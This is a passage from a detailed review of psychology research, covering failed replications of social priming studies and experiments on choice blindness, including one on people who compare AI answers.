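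### Professors and hostile sentences in many laboratories

The test of the professor study was unusually fair because Dijksterhuis helped design it. He and two colleagues first reran the experiment twice. The advantage for people who thought about professors shrank to 2 or 3%, and only men showed it. Dijksterhuis then advised O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues, who based the protocol for their *Registered Replication Report* (2018) on those reruns and planned to compare men with women.

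Students spent five minutes writing about themselves as a typical professor or a typical hooligan. They then answered 30 general-knowledge questions, supposedly for a different researcher. Forty laboratories collected data, and 23 of them recruited enough men and women to be included in the main analysis. Among the 4,493 students at those 23 laboratories, the two groups' scores differed by 0.14 percentage points, or less than a twentieth of a question, and the effect was no larger for men.

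A third classic experiment, by Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer in 1979, concerned judgements of other people. Participants unscrambled either mostly hostile or mostly neutral phrases, then read about a man named Donald whose behaviour might or might not have been hostile. Those given mostly hostile phrases rated him about 3 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10. Bargh had borrowed his word task from this experiment. McCarthy and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer*, repeated it in 26 laboratories, and in the 22 that qualified for the main analysis the difference was 0.08 points. The effect was in the original direction and statistically significant, since the confidence interval (0.004 to 0.16) just excludes zero, but the replication failed on size because the effect was less than a thirtieth of the original.

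Wyer had warned beforehand that the setting might matter. He and Srull had tested people in groups of four to eight, while the 2018 laboratories used lecture halls with at least 50 people. McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues (2021), in *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect*, therefore ran the experiment in laboratory rooms again. Each of 29 laboratories ran a close replication with the standard materials and a conceptual replication with phrases and a story it had written and tested on its own students. The effect was d = 0.09 in the close replications and d = 0.05 in the conceptual ones, and neither differed significantly from zero. If the true effect is 0.09, an experiment would need about 1,900 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The team advised other researchers to stop looking for the effect with these methods.

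### Seventy close replications

Mac Giolla and colleagues tried to find every close replication of a social priming study. They collected 70 attempts to repeat 49 findings, with about ten times as many participants as the original studies. The original researchers had reported all 49 findings as significant. Only 12 of the replications, or 17%, were significant in the original direction, and 94% found a smaller effect than the original. The average effect size (d) fell from 0.72 to 0.14.

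Even that low average hides a sharp division. What best predicted success was whether the team included an author of the original study.

| Who ran the replication | Attempts | Significant in the original direction | Average d (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team with an original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.58) |
| An independent team | 52 | 0 | 0.002 (−0.03 to 0.03) |

The typical replication had 126 participants. If the true effect were 0.4, a study of that size with two equal groups would detect it about 60% of the time, so around 30 of the 52 independent attempts should have succeeded. If none of the effects existed, chance would normally produce one or two successes.

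One explanation for the division is that the original researchers know how to make the effects appear, but more than 160 people worked on the independent replications, so this skill would have to be very rare. Another explanation is that teams with a stake in a finding had more freedom in what they analysed and reported. Of the 27 preregistered attempts in the review, only one succeeded. The other 11 successes were not preregistered, which fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

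The review's main weakness is how the findings were chosen. Independent teams had tested only 35 of the 49, and they may have picked effects that already looked doubtful. Mac Giolla and colleagues accept this, but argue that defenders of social priming now have to produce some successful replications by independent teams.

### The case for social priming

The main evidence for social priming comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. In 2016 Evan Weingarten and colleagues averaged 352 effects of words connected with behaviour, such as "run" or "make", and found d = 0.35. *Priming Behavior* (2023), by Dai, Yang and colleagues, combined 862 effects from 351 studies and found d = 0.37. It included cues that suggest an action, such as "achieve", and cues that don't, such as "church" or a picture of money. The average stayed positive under several corrections for publication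 bias.

Weingarten's team also found stronger effects when people valued the goal that the words suggested. In Dai's data, making a behaviour less valuable weakened the effect of cues that suggested an action, but not of other cues. If this pattern is reliable, it is evidence of a real process, because random error should not depend on what people value. But Replication Index's *Priming*, a critique that Schimmack published in 2026, points out that 89% of the studies in the meta-analysis did not vary how much people valued the behaviour, so the pattern rests on a small part of the data.

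Defenders also appeal to hidden moderators, unrecorded details of context that might explain any single failure. Such details are less likely to explain 52 failures, because Mac Giolla and colleagues found that sampling error accounts for virtually all of the variation among the independent replications. A condition the effect depends on would have to be missing from every one of them.

Baumeister, Bushman and Tice (2023), in *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology*, offer a more specific explanation. They concede that priming's record in such projects is "dismal", with essentially no success in more than a dozen attempts. But they think participants in large replications are often bored or careless. Many projects discarded 20 to 40% of their data, and in some the manipulation failed, as when an attempt to make people sad leaves them no sadder than anyone else. Baumeister and colleagues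 blame incentives, arguing that a researcher testing a new theory takes great care over each session because they need a significant result, while one of forty teams in a replication will get the same publication whatever the result.

This may well explain some failures in social psychology, especially for experiments that depend on strong emotion. It works less well as a defence of social priming, which is supposed to happen without effort or intention. The words also seem to have registered in Doyen's first experiment, since students who had read them recognised the old-age theme more often than chance, yet they walked no more slowly. Bargh replied that people had noticed too much. If both too little and too much attention can make an effect vanish, its defenders need to say in advance how much is right. A researcher who needs a significant result also has a reason to analyse the data in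 ways that favour one, as well as to run the sessions carefully.

### How a large average can mislead

Combining hundreds of studies reduces random error but does not correct the bias from selective publication. Suppose 1,000 studies with 20 people per group test a cue that has no effect. About 25 will find a significant effect in the expected direction, with an average d of nearly 0.8. If journals publish all of those and only 25 of the other 975, the average of the 50 published studies will be about 0.38, with a confidence interval from roughly 0.25 to 0.5. With ten times as many studies, selected in the same way, the interval narrows to about 0.34 to 0.42, although the true effect is still zero.

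Far fewer than 950 studies need to go unpublished if researchers can choose among several outcomes or decide afterwards whom to exclude. If those choices let a quarter of the studies reach significance, 100 studies will supply the 25 successes, and only 50 have to go unpublished, which may seem more plausible than 950 out of 1,000.

Statistical corrections use patterns in the reported results to estimate what is missing, for instance by checking whether small studies report larger effects than big ones. According to Replication Index, small studies do report larger effects in Dai's data, and one correction for this lowers the average from 0.37 to 0.29. But how well a correction performs depends on how much selective reporting there was, which nobody knows. The professor studies are a reason for caution, because a 2017 statistical analysis of 18 published results on professor priming concluded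 that they contained real evidence, and the next year O'Donnell's team found essentially no effect.

Registered replications avoid this problem. Their results are consistent with those of the preregistered studies in Dai's own meta-analysis, which averaged d = 0.02 by Schimmack's account. Only 3 of the 224 reports were preregistered, so this is weak evidence by itself. A 2019 meta-analysis of money priming adds support, because it found significant effects in published and unpublished reports but not in preregistered ones.

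The meta-analyses and the replications could both be right. Dai and colleagues covered a much wider range of cues than independent teams have tried to replicate, and the average effect can be positive even if only some of the effects are real. Schimmack allows that some may be real, but objects that nobody can say which ones, because the meta-analysis does not identify a single procedure that reliably works. His objection seems right, so it is premature for Dai and colleagues to conclude that the field can move on from asking whether priming exists.

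### Do the effects cancel out?

A newer defence holds that averages hide the effect of priming. Aytürk and Saribay (2026), in the journal *Self and Identity*, suggest that the same cue means different things to different people. "Elderly" might remind one person of a frail grandparent and another of an energetic retiree. If the first slows down and the second speeds up, the group average will show no effect.

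In *Individual Differences Do Not Salvage The Priming Train Wreck* (Replication Index, 2026), Schimmack replies that differences between people can explain why a real effect varies but can't show that there is an effect. Joseph Cesario and colleagues reported in 2006 that old-age words slowed people who liked the elderly and sped up people who didn't, but their analysis had only about 67 participants. Detecting that two groups respond differently usually takes far more people than detecting an overall effect. Schimmack does welcome Aytürk and Saribay's proposal to test each person many times, which could show whether someone consistently responds to a cue in their own way.

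If old-age words slow some people and speed up others, as they suggest, walking times should vary more among people who read those words. In Doyen's first experiment, the standard deviation was 2.15 seconds with old-age words and 1.11 with neutral ones. But two people who each took ten extra seconds could have produced the whole difference. In the second experiment, when experimenters expected slow walking, the standard deviations were almost the same, at 0.36 and 0.31 seconds. Anyone with the full data from a large replication could make this comparison properly.

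### What this does to the argument about self-knowledge

The replications remove some of the most vivid examples of the influence claim. The slow walkers and the quiz-takers can no longer be cited as people who overlooked an influence on their behavior, because there was probably no such influence. The replications don't directly undermine the 1977 paper, which appeared long before the priming experiments and whose word-pair study required only that one word bring another to mind.

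Even if Dai and colleagues are right that many cues affect behaviour, their data would not show that people are unaware of the influence. By Schimmack's count, 84% of the effects came from cues that people could plainly see, and only 38% came from studies that questioned participants carefully, step by step, about what they had noticed. Someone who sees the word "achieve" and decides to try harder may know that the word prompted the decision.

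The failed replications don't show whether people can detect real influences, because testing that requires an influence that works. Doyen's second experiment may contain one. Students who were given old-age words by an experimenter who expected slowness walked more slowly, and they also tended to say that they had walked more slowly than usual. This is weak evidence that they noticed the change in their own behaviour, because only about 25 students were in that half of the experiment and the published test statistic does not match its p-value. Across the whole experiment, 95% of the students given old-age words denied that the sentences had anything to do with how they walked. If the words slowed them, this is the failure of self-knowledge that Nisbett and Wilson described, in which people know about the stimulus and the response but miss the connection. If the experimenter's manner slowed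 them, they were right about the sentences, and Doyen and colleagues did not ask them about the experimenter.

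## Choice blindness: how often swapped choices pass without comment

In most of the experiments described so far, psychologists inferred a hidden influence from averages. They could not say which participants it had affected, and sometimes there was probably no influence at all. Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, of Lund University in Sweden, avoided this problem by letting a person choose between two things, secretly handing over the rejected one, and asking why the person had chosen it. The experimenter saw the original choice, so they know without statistics that the person is explaining a choice they didn't make. People show choice blindness when they don't report that the option presented as their choice is the one they rejected.

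The term "choice blindness" comes from change blindness, the failure to notice a change in a scene when something briefly interrupts the view. In a 1998 experiment by Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin, a stranger asked people on a university campus for directions. Two men carrying a door walked between them, and one of the carriers took the stranger's place. Of the 15 people tested, 7 noticed. But it hardly mattered to them who was asking. Johansson and Hall wanted to know whether people would be more likely to notice a change to something they had just chosen.

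### The 2005 experiment

Johansson, Hall and two colleagues recruited 120 people for what they described as a study of choice and facial attractiveness. *Choice Blindness*, Johansson's doctoral thesis (2006), sets out the procedure. The experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter laid both face down and slid the chosen one across the table. On some trials, the participant then picked it up and explained the choice.

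Each participant saw 15 pairs of faces. For the 7th, 10th and 14th pairs, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each visible one, showing the opposite face. After laying the cards face down, the experimenter slid the hidden card across to the participant and covered the other with a sleeve. The participant could see neither face for about two seconds, then picked up the face they had rejected and was asked to explain why they preferred it. Each participant also explained three choices that had not been swapped, for comparison.

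Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and others could take as long as they liked. The team also used two sets of faces for the swaps. Independent raters gave them average similarity scores of 5.7 and 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 10.

The team excluded two people who saw through the trick because the experimenter performed it badly. The remaining 118 people reported 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%, when they happened. This measure, concurrent detection, included any sign that something had gone wrong, even if the person didn't say what. People reported more swaps when they had unlimited time, but the similarity of the faces made no significant difference. Even with unlimited time and the less similar faces, people reported no more than 27% of the swaps.

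In an interview afterwards, the experimenters asked increasingly specific questions, starting with what people thought of the experiment. Finally they revealed the trick and asked whether people had noticed anything like it. Those who said yes picked out any of their chosen photographs that they thought the experimenter had swapped. Correct picks counted as retrospective detections, even if the person also picked unswapped photographs. This brought total detections to at most 26%. Before revealing the trick, the experimenters had asked people who showed no suspicion whether they would notice such a swap. Of those who turned out to have noticed nothing, 84% had said yes.

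### Trials, people and what counts as a report

The 13% is a share of swaps, but writers sometimes mistake it for a share of people. For instance, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) write in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* that 13% of the participants detected the change. The share of participants who noticed at least one swap could be anywhere from about 14%, if the 46 reports came from people who each caught all three swaps, to 39%, if they came from 46 different people.

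The difference is clearer in a small computer study that the Lund team ran before the card experiment. Twenty-two people chose between faces, and the computer swapped five of each person's choices. Participants caught 32% of the swaps, counting both concurrent and retrospective detection, and 13 of the 22 (59%) caught at least one. Someone who has caught one swap starts looking for others, so the team also excluded every swap after a person's first detection, which lowered the detection rate to 20%. A writer could accurately cite this experiment to show either that most people notice at least one swap or that most swaps go unnoticed.

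The number of detections depends just as much on what counts as a report. If the 2005 team had ended the interview after asking whether people found anything odd, they would have recorded only one retrospective detection. In a field study reported in *This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014), pedestrians picked someone out of a line-up and then saw a different person presented as their choice. About 32% objected at once, but about 60% had reported the change by the end of a later questionnaire. Marchant and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Claire Petitmengin's group in which detection was 33% under the usual procedure and 80% when an interviewer first helped people recall how they had chosen.

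Teams also disagree about whether to count explanations that fit the original choice as detections. In the 2005 experiment, one woman said she had chosen the face because it was smiling, while holding a photograph of a solemn one. The Lund team did not count this as a detection. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) counted an explanation as a report of the swap if it clearly and explicitly referred to the original choice. About 11% of the explanations for swapped faces in 2005 could only have been about the original face. Counting all of them as reports would raise the 2005 detection rate from 13% to a little over 20%.

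### Later experiments from Lund

The Lund group has since run conceptual replications, using swaps with many other materials. The Choice Blindness Lab's *Publications* includes studies of taste, smell, moral opinions, political attitudes and speech.

In a 2010 study by Hall and colleagues, 180 supermarket shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, chose one and then sampled it again. Each jar held a different product at each end, so the experimenters could swap the products by turning the jars over between samples. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half. They also rated themselves as confident after a swap as after an ordinary choice.

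Choice blindness extends beyond taste in jam to moral and political views. In 2012 Hall's team gave 160 people a paper questionnaire that secretly reversed the meaning of two of the statements they had rated. According to Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, people noticed between a third and a half of the reversals at once. The original paper emphasised that 69% of participants missed at least one of the two, so 31% caught both. During a Swedish election campaign, the group altered 162 people's answers to a survey on issues that divided the left and right, so that the respondents appeared to support the other side. They detected no more than 22% of the altered answers.

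In the speech experiment, participants wore headphones and named the colour in which a word was printed, rather than choosing between options. The experimenters sometimes replaced a participant's voice in the headphones with a recording of the same person saying a different colour. With the best timing, participants failed to detect two thirds of these replacements.

*From Change Blindness to Choice Blindness* (Johansson, Hall and Sikström, 2008) reports mixed results from three of the group's computer experiments, each with 20 people and three swaps per person. Two pictures appeared for a second and a half, and the participant moved the cursor to the preferred one. During the movement, the whole screen flashed for a twentieth of a second, which hid the swap. Participants detected 19% of the swaps with abstract patterns and 12% with faces. In the third experiment, they also rated both faces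 after choosing, and they detected 39% of the swaps, probably because they could compare the faces again.

In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) ran a larger computer experiment with 80 people. After each choice, participants saw a face and selected the feature that had mattered most, or pressed a button marked "I actually prefer the other face." They pressed the button after 23% of ordinary swaps and after fewer than 2% of unaltered choices. In another condition, the computer forced the cursor towards the face they didn't want, then showed them that face. They rejected it 73% of the time, so they were much more likely to object when the computer had redirected their movement.

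In one condition, the computer forced the cursor the wrong way but then showed the face the person had wanted. People rejected that face 59% of the time, apparently judging by where the cursor had gone rather than by which face they had liked. An objection therefore doesn't prove that someone remembers their choice, although in an ordinary swap the cursor gives no such clue.

### Independent laboratories

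*Choice blindness in financial decision making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013) tested 98 people in Ireland on a more complicated decision. Participants read a fictional pension company's brochure and divided a hypothetical contribution among three to six funds. They spent nearly five minutes on each portfolio. About five seconds after they handed in their answer sheet, a screen displayed their portfolio for them to explain. In the second of five rounds, the experimenters replaced one fund with a similar one, and in the fourth they replaced one with a fund of very different risk.

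Twenty-four people caught the first swap, which ended the experiment for them. Of the other 74, 25 caught the second. Participants therefore caught 49 of the 172 swaps, or 28.5%. If everyone who caught the first, subtle swap would also have caught the second, obvious one, the rate rises to 37.2%. McLaughlin and Somerville emphasise that people detected no more than 37.2% of swaps, but half of their participants caught one.

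People who spent longer on their portfolios or knew more about finance detected more swaps. Each extra fund in the portfolio made detection about 6 percentage points less likely, which is unsurprising, since there was more to remember. People who already had a pension were about 25 percentage points less likely to notice. McLaughlin and Somerville suggest that this group may have been less interested in the task.

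Marchant and colleagues, working mainly in Chile, tested whether people object more readily when they have reason to doubt the experimenter. Participants chose between faces and gave a reason by pressing one of several buttons, including one marked "I chose the other card". Partway through, some of the 77 students in the first experiment saw a fake error message and asked for help. An actor playing the researcher fixed the problem either confidently or with obvious difficulty. On the next swap, 44% of students who had met the incompetent researcher pressed the "other card" button, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one. By the last swap, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. The overall rate of pressing that button was about 20%.

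In a second experiment with 41 students, the actor pretended to be another participant and praised or disparaged the laboratory in the waiting room. The overall detection rate was 14%. Five of the 20 students who heard the laboratory disparaged reported the first swap, and none of the 21 who heard it praised did. An online version with 442 people also found a small difference on the first swap. These differences rest on few detections, and in the second and third experiments the people who trusted the researchers less also raised slightly more false alarms. But the differences were in the same direction each time, which suggests that these experiments partly measure trust in the experimenter.

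Grassi and colleagues, at the University of Tübingen, found much higher reporting rates with a computer version of the task. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and in the second, 23 people chose between faces. Participants looked at the supposed choice for five seconds before explaining it aloud. They reported 56% of the swaps at once with the photographs and 60% with the faces. When the experimenters later showed them all the pairs and asked which choices had been altered, the total share reported rose to 92% and 72%.

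Other independent teams have extended the finding to voices and to objects that people could touch but not see. In both cases, people detected swaps more easily when the two options were less alike. Grassi and colleagues also cite studies in which people noticed most of the swaps. Children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate detected about 85% of them. Adults who had answered questions about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, noticed almost every altered answer.

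### People who compare AI answers

Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Wu tested whether the people who make such judgements would notice if their choice was swapped. He recruited 50 participants through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and had each of them choose between two possible AI answers in 20 conversations. After half of the choices, he showed them one answer on a new page, under a heading saying they had selected it as better, and asked them to justify the choice in writing. Four times per person, this was the answer they had rejected.

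Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. A report counted only if they said that this was not the answer they had selected, and criticising the answer was not enough. Eleven people made all 18 reports. Of the 39 who reported none, nine described the swap in a questionnaire at the end. In total, 20 of the 50 participants, or 40%, showed some awareness.

Many of the preferences were probably weak, which helps explain the low detection rate. The conversations came from a public dataset that records which answer an earlier annotator preferred, and Wu's participants agreed with those annotators only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The participants were also reading unfamiliar text, had no button for reporting an error and could no longer see the other answer. Professional annotation tools often keep both answers on the screen and usually don't ask for a justification.

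Wu treats the result as a warning that the preferences used to train AI models are less stable than developers assume. The result supports this only indirectly, because a person can have a stable preference and still fail to object to a misleading page. We also can't infer how many real training labels are wrong, since annotation tools don't normally swap people's answers.

### Why there is no single rate

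The table gives the share of swaps that people reported. "In all" includes reports made after the experiment.

| Team | Options | People | Swaps reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lund (2005) | Faces on cards | 118 | 13% at once, at most 26% in all |
| Lund (2008) | Patterns on a computer | 20 | 19% in all |
| Lund (2008) | Faces on a computer | 20 | 12% in all |
| Lund (2008) | Faces on a computer, both rated | 20 | 39% in all |
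| Lund (2010) | Jam and tea | 180 | at most a third in all |
| Lund (2012) | Moral statements | 160 | 33–50% at once |
| Lund (2013) | Political survey answers | 162 | at most 22% |
| Lund and Goldsmiths (Vogel and colleagues) | Faces on a computer | 80 | 23% at once |
| McLaughlin and Somerville | Pension funds | 98 | 28.5–37.2% in all |
| Marchant and colleagues, first experiment | Faces on a computer | 77 | 20% at once |
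| Marchant and colleagues, second experiment | Faces on a computer | 41 | 14% at once |
| Grassi and colleagues, first experiment | Photographs on a computer | 41 | 56% at once, 92% in all |
| Grassi and colleagues, second experiment | Faces on a computer | 23 | 60% at once, 72% in all |
| Wu | AI answers | 50 | 9% at once |

People failed to report many of the swaps in all of these experiments, including those run by teams with no members from Lund. The rate varies so widely that a statement such as "people miss 80% of swaps" means little without a description of the procedure.

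The number of swaps probably explains the high rates in Tübingen better than the use of a computer, because other computer versions found rates as low as in the card experiment. Grassi and colleagues swapped eight choices per person, while most of the others swapped two to four, and people reported more of the swaps as the experiment went on. On the first swap, only 10 of the 41 people (24%) in the photograph experiment said anything, compared with 10 of 77 (13%) in Marchant's first experiment. Chance could produce a gap that size in samples this small.

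The wording of the response may matter too. Vogel's participants had to press a button to say that they preferred the other face. Someone who noticed the swap but liked both faces equally would have no reason to press it. The Lund team wrote in 2005 that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if they had been told to look for changes.

There seems to be no meta-analysis of these detection rates or registered replication report. Few of the repetitions closely replicate the card trick. According to Lumen Learning's teaching page *Pitfalls to Problem Solving*, the BBC remade the trick for television and 80% of participants noticed nothing, but nobody published the data.

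This gap in the evidence matters less for choice blindness than it did for social priming, where small studies could find an effect by luck. If people reported nearly every swap, 118 people would almost never leave 87% of swaps unreported by chance. Selective publication could still distort the typical rate, because an experiment in which everyone noticed the trick would be hard to publish. A registered replication report with the original cards and interview and a fixed scoring rule would give a rate that researchers could compare with others.

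### The reasons people gave

Whether a person who says nothing about a swap has confabulated depends on the explanation they give. In 2005, one man who had received the wrong photograph explained his choice by saying that he liked earrings. The woman in the photograph was wearing them, but the woman he had chosen was not, so they can't have been his reason. Such cases are the best evidence in this literature that healthy people sometimes give false reasons for a choice, because they don't depend on group averages or on a theory about hidden influences.

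They are also a minority. Three of the teams sorted the explanations for unreported swaps according to which option they fitted.

| Experiment | Fits only the option shown | Fits the original choice | Fits either, or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces on cards (2005) | 13% | 11% | 76% |
| Pension funds | 20% | 62% | 18% |
| AI answers | 23% | 38% | 39% |

The teams used different rules for classifying explanations, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The Lund team included an explanation in the first two columns only if all three raters agreed. McLaughlin and Somerville told raters to be cautious about calling something a confabulation when a detail could apply to both funds. Wu used language models to sort the justifications and then checked the results by hand.

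The last column includes remarks such as "just a nice shape of the face". The participant may have made this up on seeing the wrong face, or it may equally have been the reason for the original choice. In the pension study, most people who missed the swap kept describing the fund they had originally picked. One participant had chosen a fund of American and European bonds, was shown a biotechnology fund instead, and explained the choice by saying that the fund held European government bonds. That person described the original choice accurately but overlooked what was on the screen, which is a failure of attention rather than self-knowledge.

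Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap scored them for emotion, detail and certainty, and the Lund team found no significant difference between swapped and ordinary choices. Johansson and his co-authors suggested that, on a radical reading, ordinary explanations might be confabulations too. But explanations can sound alike and still come from different sources. Someone who believes they chose the face in their hand will talk about it as they would about any other choice. The comparison does show that a listener can't use confidence or detail to tell which reasons are true.

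Whether the man with the earrings confabulated also depends on what he believed. If he had noticed the swap and was only being polite to the experimenter, he knew his reason was false.

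## Choice blindness: do silent participants fail to notice the swap?

The man who praised the earrings may have known that he was holding the wrong photograph. James Moore and Patrick Haggard raised this possibility in a 2006 commentary on the Lund group's experiments. If participants often notice a swap and don't say so, which is called covert detection, then many of the participants researchers have called blind to their choices were being polite or were unsure what the experimenter wanted.

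Johansson replied in his thesis that silent participants who had noticed the swap would have had to behave very oddly. They would have had to claim confidently that they would notice such a swap, feign surprise when the experimenters revealed it, and then falsely deny having seen it. By that time the group had tested about 470 people and counted about 790 swaps as undetected, and he doubted that it had misclassified all of them. He is surely right, but covert detection would matter even if it explained only half of them.

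### Swaps that people identified afterwards

The most direct test is the Tübingen study, *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, in which participants reported 56% of the swapped photographs and 60% of the swapped faces at the time. While they looked at each supposed choice, an eye tracker measured the size of one pupil, which widens when a person is surprised. At the end, the experimenters revealed that some choices had been swapped, and participants marked the pairs they thought had been swapped on a sheet showing all 30 pairs in a new order.

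| | Photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps not reported at the time but marked later | 115 of 138 (83%) | 20 of 68 (29%) |
| Swaps reported at the time and marked later | 86% | 53% |
| Ordinary pairs marked by mistake | 3% | 9% |
| Extra pupil widening, reported swaps | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Extra pupil widening, swaps only marked later | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Extra pupil widening, swaps never identified | 0.25 | 0.53 |

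The pupil figures are standardised differences between swapped and ordinary choices. All are clearly above zero except the 0.25, which comes from only 16 trials.

Grassi and colleagues combined the two experiments and concluded that about two thirds of the unreported swaps were covert detections. They call their evidence conclusive. The combined figure obscures a large difference between the experiments. Participants later identified most of the swapped photographs they had not reported, but fewer than a third of the swapped faces.

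The participants' own accounts support the idea that people can notice a swap without mentioning it. Ten people in the photograph experiment never mentioned a swap during the task, and nine of them said afterwards that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others reported some swaps but not all, and most of those who explained their silence said they had thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the program had a fault. One person exclaimed at the first two swaps that they hadn't chosen that picture, but then gave reasons for choosing it.

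### Remembering a choice is not noticing a swap

Suppose Nadia prefers a photograph of a beach to one of a harbour. The computer shows her the harbour as her choice, and she explains that she likes the boats. Later the experimenter tells her about the swaps and shows her the two pictures again. She remembers talking about the boats, sees that she likes the beach better, and works out that the pictures must have been swapped. She marks the right pair even though she didn't notice the swap when it happened.

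Photographs of different scenes are easy to remember, which would help people notice swaps at the time but also help them work out the answer later, as Nadia did. The high figure for photographs therefore doesn't favour either explanation. Grassi and colleagues accept that later inference and the memorability of the pictures may affect these reports.

The figure for faces has the opposite problem. Participants marked only 53% of the swapped faces they had reported aloud, so the memory test misses many swaps that people certainly noticed. We can roughly correct for this by assuming that people mark 53% of the swaps they noticed, whether or not they spoke up, and 9% of those they didn't notice. They would then have noticed about 47% of the swapped faces they let pass. The same calculation for photographs gives 96%. These estimates are too high if many people reasoned as Nadia did, and too low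 if speaking up helped people remember a swap.

People's remarks before anyone told them about the swaps are better evidence. When the experimenters asked whether they had noticed anything special, 30 of the 41 people in the photograph experiment mentioned the changed pictures. At least three of them had reported nothing during the task. Another participant said at the second swap that this was the second time they had seen a picture they hadn't selected. These remarks don't show how many of the eight swaps each person noticed, but some silent participants clearly knew that pictures had been changed.

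The face experiment also shows that people may not mention swaps they noticed when the question is open. Nine of the 20 people who answered the open question said nothing about the swaps, although all but one of the 23 participants had reported at least one aloud. At least eight people therefore left out something they had noticed. The Lund team's first question, which asked about anything odd, produced a single detection in 2005 and was probably no better. But the team then described the trick and asked about it directly, and total detections still came to no more than 26%.

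### What a wider pupil means

If the pupil widens because a picture is unexpected, then people who did not report a swap were often surprised by it. But pupils also widen with mental effort. The participants were about to give reasons for choosing the picture in front of them, which may be harder when they like it less. The brain may also register a mismatch without the person becoming aware of it. A 2024 brain-scanning study of choice blindness has the same ambiguity, since swaps activated areas involved in surprise and in monitoring errors.

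The swaps that people neither reported nor marked are hard to interpret. People's pupils widened on these too, so either they noticed the swaps and then forgot them, or their pupils responded to something they hadn't noticed. Pupil size also didn't predict which swaps people would report. Grassi and colleagues take the similar responses as a sign that people noticed both the reported and the unreported swaps, but they had usable recordings from only 35 and 21 people and acknowledge that they could have missed a real difference.

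The Lund group has used pupil size to argue the opposite. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) cited early recordings in which pupils widened for reported swaps but not for unreported ones, and took this as strong support for the view that people were unaware of the unreported swaps. According to Grassi and colleagues, the five researchers who made those recordings wrote in 2023 that pupils also widen for unreported swaps, though less than for reported ones, and attributed the widening to effort. They may be right, but if unchanged pupils were evidence that people hadn't noticed the swaps, wider pupils should be at least weak evidence that they had.

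An experimenter could test the effort explanation by openly handing people the picture they rejected and asking what someone might like about it. If their pupils widen as much as in the swap experiments, the widening in those experiments is not evidence that anyone noticed the swap.

### Doubting the experimenter

In their registered report, Marchant and colleagues tried to change people's willingness to report swaps by having the actor handle a fake computer error either competently or incompetently. The first swap came before the error, and between 11 and 15% of each group reported it, including a control group that never saw the error.

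| Group | Next swap | Last swap |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetent researcher | 44% | 30% |
| Competent researcher | 11% | 15% |
| No computer error | 13% | 29% |

The difference between the groups faded by the last swap, partly because the control group had begun to report more swaps. Spending three minutes with an incompetent researcher can't have changed how well people had seen the earlier faces, and the groups were equally confident in their choices.

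Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap gives people a faint sense of error, which they report only if it passes some threshold, and that doubts about the experimenter lower the threshold. But a lower threshold should also produce more false alarms, in which people say an unaltered choice is wrong. In the standard model of such decisions, which assumes that the sense of error follows a bell curve, lowering the threshold enough to raise detection from 11% to 44% would raise false alarms from 1.5% to about 14%. The actual rate after the computer error was 1.5% with the competent researcher and 2.2% with the incompetent one.

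Two other explanations fit those numbers better. Some people may have been sure about the swaps all along and become more willing to say so, which would add correct reports without adding false ones. Or they may have started looking more carefully, in which case they had been missing swaps before. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Other evidence on whether politeness keeps people quiet is mixed. If it does, people who score high on questionnaires about compliance or wanting to make a good impression should report fewer swaps. Marchant and colleagues say that such traits have consistently failed to explain detection, while Grassi and colleagues call the results mixed. In a 2023 preprint, members of the Lund group reported that people miss some false feedback even when they are explicitly asked to detect it. Reluctance to speak up can't explain those failures,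 though it may explain many of the others.

### A guided interview

In a 2013 study by Claire Petitmengin's group, helping people recall how they had chosen raised detection of the swap from 33% to 80%. Even without this help, detection was well above the 13% of swaps that people reported at once in the original card experiment. Marchant and colleagues used the 2013 study to plan their sample size.

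The interview may have brought out something people had already noticed, or it may have strengthened their memory of the choice so they could compare it with the photograph. Either way, they still had information about the original choice and often didn't use it without help. This fits Ericsson and Simon's view that people can often recall what they attended to if someone asks in the right way. But careful questioning about one choice could also make people suspicious of it.

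The 80% is also easy to overinterpret. To detect a swap, a person has to remember which option they chose, but not why. Someone could catch every swap and still be wrong about their reasons, so detection rates, whether high or low, don't show whether Nisbett and Wilson were right.

### Later choices

The Lund group's best evidence that people sincerely accept the swapped option comes from how those people behave afterwards. Johansson and colleagues had 40 people choose a face from each of 15 pairs and used the card trick on three of each person's choices. People explained these choices and rated both faces. They then chose from all the pairs again, with no swaps, and finally rated every face on its own.

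After an ordinary choice, people picked the same face again 93% of the time, but after a swap they did so only 57% of the time. When they hadn't reported the swap, the figure was 44%, so in most of these cases they chose the face they had originally rejected. In the final ratings, on a ten-point scale, people rated the face they had first chosen 1.2 points above the other after an ordinary choice, but only 0.2 points above it after a swap.

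The 44% may exaggerate the effect, because people with a weak preference are more likely both to miss a swap and to choose differently next time. Comparing the 93% with the 57% avoids this problem, because the 57% includes the swaps people noticed. The difference is large, and the experimenters decided which choices to swap, so the swaps very probably caused it.

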